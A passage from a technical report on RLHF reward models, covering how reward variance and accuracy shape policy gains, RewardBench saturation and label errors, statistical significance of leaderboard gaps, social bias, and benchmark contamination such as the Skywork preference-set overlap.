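A formula for the first steps of training explains why neither measure is enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, take it from evolutionary biology, where it describes how selection changes the average of a trait. Applied to true quality, it gives

$$\text{gain in quality}\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)=\eta\,\rho\,s_r\,s_q$$

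η depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and the covariance is between the quality and the scores of the policy's answers to the same prompt. The right-hand side factors this covariance into ρ, $s_r$ and $s_q$. The correlation ρ measures how closely the scores follow quality. In the ideal case it equals √d, so it rises with on-policy accuracy. The spread of the scores, $s_r$, is the square root of the reward variance. The spread of true quality, $s_q$, depends only on the policy.

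The policy barely improves when either $s_r$ or ρ is tiny. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores has a tiny $s_r$, and one whose scores vary widely but have little to do with quality has a tiny ρ.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on six small policies. The policies labelled SFT had been fine-tuned only on example answers, and the Instruct models were Meta's finished assistants. The table shows how much each policy's true quality improved, again as judged by ArmoRM. The first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score.

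| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
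| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Three reward models each rank first for at least one policy. Some of the leads are too small to matter, such as 0.176 against 0.173 for Pythia-1B. But RM-Tulu-V2-8B is clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT and the worst for the Instruct version of the same model.

For a developer choosing a reward model by one measure alone, RewardBench was a much better guide than reward variance in this small sample. The top model on RewardBench was the best choice for four of the six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six, yet it came last for four of them and third for the other two.

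Shang and colleagues found a larger reversal among their 13 reward models. InternLM2's 1.8B reward model improved the policy OLMo-2-1B the most, raising its true quality by 0.281. But it lowered the true quality of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945, while the other twelve raised it by 0.348 to 0.457. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% for both policies, because the researchers measured it on the same fixed pairs.

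### Mistakes that do no harm

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that some mistakes barely affect training and others speed it up. If a bad answer scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it less likely, even if the reward model wrongly ranked it above another bad answer.

A mistake can help when the policy is likely to settle for a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a true quality of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the others −1. The policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average is −0.62. In the simplest version of the theory, the number behind each answer's probability grows at a rate of

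$$\text{probability}\times(\text{score}-\text{average score})$$

With correct scores, the rates are 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer first and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the rates become about 0.020 and −0.004, and the policy moves towards the best answer instead.

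Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. A program scored the answers under one of two rules. The first gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the second gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier, the first rule could lead the policy to learn only that one. The second rule could teach the policy both, but in the setting they plotted, it did so in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither.

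### Does longer training or GRPO change the result?

High reward variance helps most at the start of training, while low accuracy does more damage later. In the Pythia experiments, true quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given quality with less drift from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues therefore don't recommend ignoring accuracy, which protects against overoptimization.

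Among the public reward models, the less accurate RM-Gemma-2B gave a score that rose almost twice as much as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's for about the same improvement in true quality. When Llama-3.2-1B SFT was trained with RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model's score rose by 0.898 and true quality by 0.274. With GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the score rose by 0.484 and true quality by 0.278.

Another objection is that GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. In the two-answer example, a group with one copy of each answer gives A a value of +1 and B a value of −1, whether the original gap was 1 or 0.01, so the hundredfold difference in the first step disappears. GRPO removes $s_r$ from the formula for early gains and leaves ρ and $s_q$, so how well the reward model orders the policy's own answers matters more.

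But rescaling also enlarges errors. Suppose each score contains a random error of about 0.1. If the true gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1, the reward model almost always scores the right answer higher. If the gap is 0.01, it does so only about 53% of the time, yet GRPO takes an equally large step. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result under its own assumptions, that the minimum noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

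Whether the division helps therefore depends on how reliable small score differences are. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that it speeds up training under certain conditions. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that it does harm when scores are noisy and close together. With a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division improved the quality and variety of the policy's answers.

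Razin and colleagues repeated three of their public reward model tests with GRPO. The best reward model still differed between policies. However, RM-Tulu-V2-8B no longer had a clear lead on Llama-3.2-1B SFT, where all four results fell between 0.274 and 0.290. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest reward variance for all three policies but still came first for two of them, though one of those leads was within the margin of error.

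### Can reward variance be used to choose a reward model?

No one seems to have run a large, direct test of whether reward variance helps in choosing between public reward models. Later work has mostly used reward variance for other purposes. *MMR1* (2025) uses it to choose training prompts, on the grounds that a policy learns more from prompts where its answers receive different scores. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) spreads out the scores within each GRPO group while keeping their average and order. This leaves accuracy unchanged, so it can't correct a reward model that prefers the wrong answers.

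*AgentOmnia* (2026) comes closer to a selection test. It rates reward models for GRPO-style training on five properties, including whether the sizes of their scores are consistent and whether they give the same answer the same score each time. A reward model must meet a minimum on every property, so a high result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

The most promising evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested the covariance instead of reward variance alone. They made eight altered versions of one reward model, each with different preferences for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. Before training, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from the policy and scored the answers with every version. They used two stronger reward models as the standard of true quality.

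Over the first 30 training steps, the versions' ranking by covariance had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with their ranking by effect on true quality. By step 200, the ranking had reversed with both RLOO and GRPO. However, the order stayed the same for three real upgrades to the reward model.

These were versions of one reward model, trained on one small base model, so the result may not hold for a leaderboard of unrelated systems. The method also needs a trusted judge of true quality, though only for a few thousand answers. Because its forecasts can become unreliable within 200 steps, a developer would need to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

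## Why did RewardBench saturate, and do its successors separate the best models?

A benchmark is saturated, and no longer useful, once every good model gets nearly every item right. RewardBench was close to saturation by the end of 2024. When Ai2 launched it in March of that year, the top model was Starling-RM-34B, whose score Lambert and colleagues later gave as 81.4. ArmoRM had reached 89.0 by the middle of the year, and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, also from 2024, reached 95.1. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a dataset of human preferences, called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for evaluating the best recent reward models.

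Some of this rise comes from a change in scoring. ArmoRM's 89.0 includes the older test sets at half weight, and the model did worst on those. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists ArmoRM at 90.4, close to the plain average of its scores on the four main sections.

Chat was the first RewardBench category to saturate. In the mid-2024 results, 18 of the top 20 models scored above 91 on it, and the best scored 99.4. ArmoRM had already reached 97.3 on Reasoning and 92.2 on Safety. Only Chat Hard still had much room for improvement, where ArmoRM scored 76.8 and no other model in the top 20 reached 70.

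Two years later, Chat Hard still accounts for most of the progress. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu et al., 2026) tested a generative judge based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that scored 95.9 on Chat, 87.6 on Chat Hard, 92.6 on Safety and 99.0 on Reasoning. Its average is about three points higher than ArmoRM's in 2024, and Chat Hard accounts for about nine tenths of that gain (own calculation).

### Did reward models get better?

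Reward models did improve, but RewardBench became a poor measure of their improvement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. Among models that scored between about 80 and the mid-90s on RewardBench, those with higher scores did not reliably score higher on the other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so many of the high scores came from variations on one successful approach.

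The table shows six of the models tested. It includes JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, each with one correct answer and one plausible but wrong answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RMB | RewardBench 2 | PPE, correctness | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 67.9 | 72.5 | 63.9 | 62.4 |
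| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 75.1 | 70.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 59.7 | 69.2 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 65.3 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks fourth of the six models on RewardBench and first on the other six benchmarks. The 0.6B model trails ArmoRM by five points on RewardBench but beats it on five of those six. Skywork reported these results for its own models, which it trained on 26 million pairs from public collections that may overlap with the benchmarks. But if the gains are even partly real, RewardBench did not measure them.

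### How many items were too easy?

An item can't help rank models if they all get it right. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on the items of several benchmarks. Six were dedicated reward models, and the other 108 were general language models, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the strongest available.

Before their main analysis, they removed items on which all 108 general models gave the same answer, and a few whose most common answer was a tie or invalid. This cut 32% of the RewardBench Safety items they tested, 30% of Chat, 17% of Reasoning and 7% of Chat Hard. Overall, it cut about a fifth of RewardBench but less than 1% of RewardBench 2 (own calculation).

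### How many labels are wrong?

Wrong labels put a ceiling on the score of a reward model that judges correctly. To find them, Land and Bikel used item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates the ability θ of each model and describes each item by a curve for the probability that a model agrees with the label:

$$P=c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, c is the agreement expected from very weak models, and d is the agreement expected from very strong ones. Agreement rises with ability on a hard but correctly labelled item, but tends to fall on a wrongly labelled one, because stronger models more often choose the other answer, which is better. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if the d = 0 curve fitted better.

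They flagged 874 items across seven benchmarks. As a check, GPT-5.4 read arguments from both sides and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. One flagged RewardBench item is a question about business etiquette in Japan. The chosen response claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected one sensibly discusses hierarchy, titles and punctuality.

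Many errors arose because benchmark builders applied rules mechanically, for example by using a program that accepts any answer that meets a formatting constraint. Other errors were already in the source datasets. Some items have no better answer. In one RM-Bench item, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both responses are refusals that treat the question as a request for help with domestic violence.

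Land and Bikel flagged the labels of about 9% of the items they tested in each of Chat and Chat Hard, 3% in Safety and 0.3% in Reasoning. If all of these labels were wrong, a judge that was right about every item would score 94.6 on RewardBench (own calculation). Scores began rising more slowly near that level, so part of the missing 5% may be due to wrong labels rather than poor judgment.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), by contrast, found little sign of label errors. It took 50 RewardBench items from those that its ten best reward models most often got wrong, where label errors should be common. Three doctoral students judged each item, and their majority verdict matched 98% of the labels. With only 50 items, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 89%. The reward models may also have failed mostly on deliberately tricky pairs with correct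 labels. Still, this check used people, while Land and Bikel relied mainly on language models, which can share a mistaken opinion.

AI auditors also disagree about what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the test set of Anthropic's preference data, part of which is in RewardBench's older sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors there. Models from at least two of the three AI providers agreed on only 118 of them, and models from all three agreed on only 38. The providers' models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. So 94.6 is a rough estimate of RewardBench's ceiling and could easily be off by a couple of points.

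### How the successors made room

RewardBench 2 is harder mainly because it has four responses per item instead of two and its questions are more difficult. Scores at its release were about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. INF-ORM, for example, fell from 95.1 to 76.5.

The extra responses explain at most about half of that drop. If INF-ORM had beaten each of three rejected responses 95.1% of the time, independently, it would have beaten all three 86.0% of the time. In practice the wins aren't independent, so it would have beaten all three somewhat more often. The remaining 9.5 points or more must come from harder content and the different scoring of ties.

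RewardBench 2's mostly unreleased prompts also help, because a reward model can't do well by having met the questions before.

But some parts of the new benchmark were nearly saturated from the start. The top model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 on focus and 96.7 on safety, but only 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions. More than a third of the points it lost were on precise instructions. That domain also has the most doubtful labels, since Land and Bikel flagged 21% of its items.

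*RM-OPD* (2026) splits each of the benchmark's four-response items into three separate pairs, so its results are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

RM-Bench has saturated fastest. Its best published score was 70.1 in October 2024. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 88.2 for an 8-billion-parameter generative judge. Wizwand's online collection of results, *reward modeling on rm bench test*, lists 96 for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

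Yue and colleagues built a judge on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that scored 86.8 on RewardBench 2, excluding the ties domain. The Skywork model that led in 2025 averages 84.7 on the same five domains, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 68.3 on its own. To build the judge, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash study 100 labelled items from each domain and write a guide to judging, then tested it on the remaining items. The guides raised its score from 68.0 to 96.4 on safety and from 45.0 to 76.1 on precise instructions.

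The underlying model hadn't changed, so much of that gain probably came from learning which answers the benchmark's builders preferred, including when they thought an assistant should refuse. Learning those preferences is useful to a developer who shares them, but it doesn't improve the model's general judgement.

JudgeBench has the most room left for improvement. *FastGuide* (2026) explains that one language model wrote both answers in each pair, so style is little help in telling which is right. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a reward model often has to work out the solution to choose correctly. GPT-4o scores 59.8, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 73.4, the highest in two comparisons from 2026, the one by Wu, Zhang and colleagues and another in *Diffusion Reward Models* by Wang, He and colleagues.

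The table compares these scores with the score that a judge that is right about every item would get if every label Land and Bikel flagged were wrong. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | High published score | Perfect judge, if flagged labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, without ties | 86.8 | 88.7 |
| RM-Bench | 88.2, or 96 on Wizwand | 91.4 |
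| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 91.6 |

By this estimate, RewardBench 2 has about two points of useful room left rather than thirteen, but the limit isn't strict. Land and Bikel flagged 10% of the Focus items they tested, yet the leading Skywork model scored 98.4 on that domain. Either many of the flagged labels are correct, or the model has learned to reproduce wrong ones.

The published scores also provide little information about the strongest general language models of late 2026, because the general models in both comparisons are older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RewardBench is still in use, for example in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026).

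### How large does a lead have to be?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between such samples. RewardBench 2 averages six domains equally, so the standard error of its overall score is

$$SE=\frac16\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

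where $p_k$ is the model's score in domain k, as a fraction, and $n_k$ is the number of prompts. For the top Skywork model, this gives about 1.1 points, if we treat the ties score as ordinary accuracy. Its 95% interval therefore runs from about 82.0 to 86.2. Precise instructions and ties contribute more than two thirds of the variance, though they contain only 14% of the prompts.

The second-placed model scored 82.1, two points lower. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the gap would have to be about 3.0 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Further down, eight models scored between 75.3 and 76.7, so their order means very little. They include INF-ORM, Claude Opus 4 and a Skywork model with only 4 billion parameters.

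Since all the models answer the same questions, a paired comparison can do better. It ignores the items that both models get right or both get wrong. If only the first model is right on b items, only the second is right on c items, and there are n items in total, the difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

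Suppose two models score 80% and 77% on 500 items. If we treat the scores as independent, the three-point gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it could easily be luck. But if the models disagree on only 45 items and the first is right on 30 of them, the standard error is 1.3 points and the lead is statistically significant.

Pairing helps more when the two models make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their right and wrong answers is 0.5, a gap on RewardBench 2 must be about 2.1 points to be significant, so the Skywork model's lead is still slightly too small. The correlation would have to be about 0.8 to separate the top and bottom of the group of eight. Land and Bikel treated models that similar as near-duplicates and left them out of their panel.

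The leaderboard's operators could show this uncertainty by resampling the items many times, ranking the models each time, and publishing the range of places each model occupies. A model might then appear as "8th to 15th" instead of 11th. Resampling each domain separately would preserve the benchmark's weights. Anyone can calculate these ranges when the results for individual items are public, as they are for RewardBench and for the models that Land and Bikel tested.

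Sampling error also matters on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. JudgeBench has two parts, of 350 and 270 pairs. On 350 pairs, a score of 73.4 has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the top model's lead of 0.4 points over the next in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' results is negligible. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons for every prompt, so it looks much larger. *RM-OPD* counts 10,782 comparisons in mathematics, coding and safety, but they come from only 1,198 prompts. A model tends to get comparisons that share a prompt right or wrong together, so treating them as independent can understate the standard error by up to a factor of three.

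Standard errors also leave out differences in how people run a test. Liu, Zeng and colleagues score Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 at 64.7 on RM-Bench, while Wu, Zhang and colleagues score it at 72.1. That gap is larger than most leads on the leaderboard.

### Is a harder benchmark more informative?

Harder benchmarks should separate the best models better, because when most models score 95%, a real difference in ability changes few answers. In the simplest version of item response theory, the information an item gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. An item that a model gets right 75% of the time therefore gives about four times as much information as one it gets right 95% of the time.

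This assumes that the item is difficult because it requires good judgement. An item can also be difficult because its label is wrong or its two answers are equally good, in which case it adds only noise.

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench with RewardBench 2 on the 17 reward models they had used for PPO. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.97, so the harder benchmark put these models in nearly the same order as the easier one. But the three models trained on flipped labels inflate this correlation too, so it is weak evidence that the benchmarks agree on which good model is best.

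Malik and colleagues found a weaker relationship for models from other developers, and suggest that developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench. The scores published by Liu, Zeng and colleagues show the same pattern. RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.84 across the eight established open reward models in their main comparison, but only 0.34 across the five that score above 93 on RewardBench (own calculations). Five models are far too few for a precise figure, but these are the models a developer would choose between.

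The newer benchmarks don't agree much with one another either. Wang, He and colleagues list scores for 16 of other developers' reward models, all of which output numbers instead of written verdicts. Across these models, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.39 with RM-Bench scores and 0.28 with JudgeBench scores. Without Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which comes first on every benchmark, the correlations fall to 0.21 and 0.08 (own calculations).

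Sampling error lowers these figures, especially for JudgeBench, but it probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B both score 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but on PPE's human votes the Nemotron model scores 64.2 and the QRM model scores 52.3, barely above chance.

The successors separate some models that RewardBench could not, but they do so by testing different things. JudgeBench mainly tests problem solving, while half of RewardBench 2's score comes from focus, safety and precise instruction following. RewardBench 2 is also harder than RewardBench, but it was no better at predicting PPO results among the reward models that matched the policy.

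### Do better scores mean less social bias?

Most reward model benchmarks barely test for social bias, so a model with a high score could still be biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, by Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models (13 dedicated reward models and 11 policies trained with DPO) with their results on tests of safety, ethics and stereotypes.

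Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to be more accurate on the tests of safety and ethics, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80. The correlations were weaker for stereotypes, which Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested with StereoSet, a dataset that offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical way to continue each short text. Models with higher RewardBench scores more often avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant.

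A single bias score can hide differences between types of stereotype. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 preferred the stereotype in about 64% of the pairs about gender and 43% of those about race, but its overall rate was 51%, which looks almost neutral. Of 16 dedicated reward models in a slightly larger sample, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite.

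The positive results for race and religion may reflect the choice of base model rather than better reward modelling, since the correlations disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same base-model family. The measurements also depend on wording. InternLM2-7B-Reward went from avoiding stereotypes overall to preferring them when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text.

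## How do benchmarks leak into the reward models they rank?

Anyone can download a public benchmark's prompts, responses and labels, so a reward model's high score may partly reflect earlier exposure to the test. The usual safeguard is an overlap check, which searches the training data for text from the benchmark.

| How the benchmark leaks | Example | Can an overlap check find it? |
|---|---|---|
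| Its items get into the training data | A preference dataset contains RewardBench prompts | Usually, if the wording is the same |
| Training prompts come from the same source | The benchmark and the training data both draw on one older dataset | Only the prompts that appear in both |
| Developers select by benchmark score | A developer trains twenty versions and releases the top scorer | No |
| Developers tune a judge's instructions on its items | A language model writes a judging guide from 100 labelled items | No |

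Contamination, meaning overlap between the benchmark and the training data, is often accidental. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that web crawlers collect benchmark pages. Users also type benchmark questions into chatbots, and those conversations can become training data. An overlap check can't detect selecting by score or tuning a judge's instructions, because neither adds benchmark text to the training data.

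### What an overlap check finds

Most checks for leakage look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. If a training prompt and a benchmark prompt share a run of, say, 13 words, the developer removes the training example.

Matching on short runs of words catches more copies but also raises more false alarms, since two unrelated programming tasks might both begin "Write a Python function that takes a list of integers and returns". Long runs miss lightly edited copies, and no run length catches a good paraphrase. "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter" and "Tell a brief tale in which a lighthouse keeper discovers a letter" share only three consecutive words. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, adds that a multiple-choice question can go undetected if someone shuffles the options or writes "a." instead of "A)". Lambert's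 textbook mentions mathematics problems that keep the words and change the numbers.

Newer checks also compare meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one that looks for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and uses a model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Claude Opus 4.6 then judges the closest matches. This check should catch many paraphrases, but it covers only prompts, and only the developer who holds the training data can run it.

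It also leaves out what the base model learned earlier. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. PPE's correctness set and JudgeBench reuse questions from well-known tests, so a reward model whose base model has memorised the answers could pick the correct response without judging the reasoning.

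### The Skywork preference set

In September 2024, the developer Skywork released 81,973 preference pairs, known as the 80K set. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward* how they selected these pairs from about 378,000 in seven public datasets. They trained two reward models on the 80K set. The 27-billion-parameter model ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 93.8, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.5.

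Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, then found that the set overlapped with the benchmark and published the details in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*. His script looked for shared runs of 7 to 13 words and listed 673 matching RewardBench prompts, about 23% of the benchmark. Of these, 233 were math problems and 297 programming problems.

The number of distinct questions was probably much lower. RewardBench repeats its programming problems in six languages, and 44 to 53 of them matched in each language, so the 297 matches may come from only about 50 problems. The published script also searches each source dataset separately and adds up the results, so it counts a prompt twice if it matches in two sources.

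Some matches were clearly the same prompt, such as a long request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Others were probably common phrases, since 5,402 training prompts matched, about eight for every listed benchmark prompt.

Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, which contained no prompts written by people. Llama 3.1 405B generated them all using the Magpie method, in which a chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates a request to follow it. Lambert wrote that he would never have expected such a dataset to be contaminated, and suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of the matching prompts. Some prompts also went from training data into the benchmark, as some of RewardBench's LLMBar prompts originally came from Alpaca, a popular training set.

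Skywork removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and released the remaining pairs, about 77,000, as version 0.2. Liu and colleagues also ran Lambert's script on two other popular preference datasets.

| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |
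| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

A fourth dataset, HelpSteer2, also overlaps with RewardBench. RewardBench 2's lead author, Saumya Malik, posted a list of 65 matches on Hugging Face. At least three preference datasets besides Skywork's therefore overlap with the benchmark, although HelpSteer2 is also one of the seven sources of Skywork's 80K set. Skywork left the matches from its other sources in version 0.2, and Liu and colleagues considered these likely to be harmless.

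Both RewardBench scores rose after retraining on the cleaned data, though they should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. The last column of the table below averages five newer benchmarks: RewardBench 2, the two parts of PPE, RMB and JudgeBench. The averages were calculated for this report from scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. They exclude RM-Bench because published scores for one of these models differ by seven points.

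| Reward model | Training data | RewardBench | Five newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | Version 0.1 | 92.5 | 65.3 |
| Skywork 8B | Version 0.2 | 93.1 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 27B | Version 0.1 | 93.8 | 66.2 |
| Skywork 27B | Version 0.2 | 94.3 | 67.3 |

Liu and colleagues also removed every remaining match and retrained, and got nearly identical results. They suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Changes of half a point could also be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

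The overlap may have had so little effect because the reward models had trained on some of RewardBench's prompts but not necessarily on its responses or labels. Lambert's script compares only prompts, and in Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote the answers and ArmoRM labelled them. Training on RewardBench's labelled pairs would probably have a much larger effect.

### What happens when developers select by score?

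A developer who never trains on a benchmark can still fit a reward model to it. Suppose a developer trains twenty reward models that are all equally good, and each benchmark score contains an independent random error of 1.1 points, about the standard error of the leading model's score on RewardBench 2. On average, the highest of twenty draws from a bell curve is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the twenty will therefore appear to be

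$$1.87\times 1.1\approx 2.1\text{ points}$$

above the true level. The developer publishes that score, and the advantage disappears on a new set of questions.

In practice the effect is smaller, because all twenty models answer the same items. If the items happen to be easy, every score rises together, and this doesn't help any one model stand out. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average lead of the best one shrinks to

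$$1.87\times 1.1\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

This gives 1.5 points when ρ is 0.5 and 0.9 points when ρ is 0.8. Checkpoints from a single training run make very similar mistakes, so choosing among them inflates the score less than choosing among unrelated models.

Selecting reward models by benchmark score favours those that got lucky, but also those that match the benchmark's fixed peculiarities, such as its builders' views on when an assistant should refuse. A larger benchmark with the same peculiarities would still favour the models that match them.

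Skywork's 2024 work shows how easily benchmark scores enter development. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, and the standard Bradley–Terry loss won by 0.1 points. After the release, they filtered the data further and reached 96.8 with the 27B model and 95.5 with the 8B model. They did not release these versions and wrote that it was unclear whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

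Such fitting may explain why the two versions of RewardBench agree less on other developers' reward models than on those Malik and colleagues trained. Malik and colleagues tuned their models for downstream performance or open-ended exploration, while other developers had an incentive to climb the original leaderboard.

However, Malik and colleagues' models also came from a few base models and two preference datasets. Outside models were more varied, so their scores would probably agree less across any two benchmarks. The pattern is consistent with fitting but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't show whether any fitting came from selecting models by score or from contamination.

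### Tuning a judge on part of the benchmark

A generative judge can learn a benchmark's preferences through its instructions, without any training. In 2026, Yue and colleagues had a language model write several judging guides for each RewardBench 2 domain except ties, using 100 labelled items from each domain. For each domain, they kept the guide that scored best on those same 100 items and tested it on the remaining items.

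The guides raised Qwen3-8B's score on the test items from 57.0 to 70.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 68.3 to 86.8, but most of that gain didn't depend on the search for the best guide, since a simpler method of writing guides had already raised it to 84.9.

Yue and colleagues disclosed how they split the data and kept the tuning and test items separate, so memorised items don't explain the gain. But both sets follow the same labelling rules, so the score measures how well a judge does after tuning on labelled examples from this benchmark. Most leaderboard entries are scored without that tuning, so ranking them together gives the tuned judge an advantage.

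The split also leaves few test items. Only 60 of the 160 precise instructions prompts remain, and DeepSeek's score of 76.1 on them has a standard error of about 5.5 points.

### Does leakage change the ranking?

If every reward model benefits equally from a leak, all the scores rise and the order stays the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) found this pattern among 47 general language models on four benchmarks. The study compared each model's results on the original questions with its results on paraphrases, allowing for paraphrases that were harder for every model. Any remaining advantage on the original wording suggests that a model has memorised the questions. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

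The method can detect large leaks. When Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, one of them fell 17 places on a set of mathematics problems after paraphrases replaced the original questions. In a simulation, contamination had to give half the models an advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the items before it noticeably changed the overall ranking.

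This is somewhat reassuring for reward model leaderboards, where many top models share training data and may therefore share its leaks. But the wrong model can still rank first when the correlation is high, and even a small leak matters when scores are close. On RewardBench 2, where a group of eight models scored within 1.4 points of one another, a leak worth two points could move a model from the bottom of that group to the top.

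Qin and colleagues' results with newer models are more worrying. When they gave no credit for leaked items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Their rule is strict, because a model might have answered some of those items correctly without memorising them. Xiao and Cheng tested older models, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so leakage may have become more uneven across models since. Neither study tested reward models.

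### How well do the remedies work?

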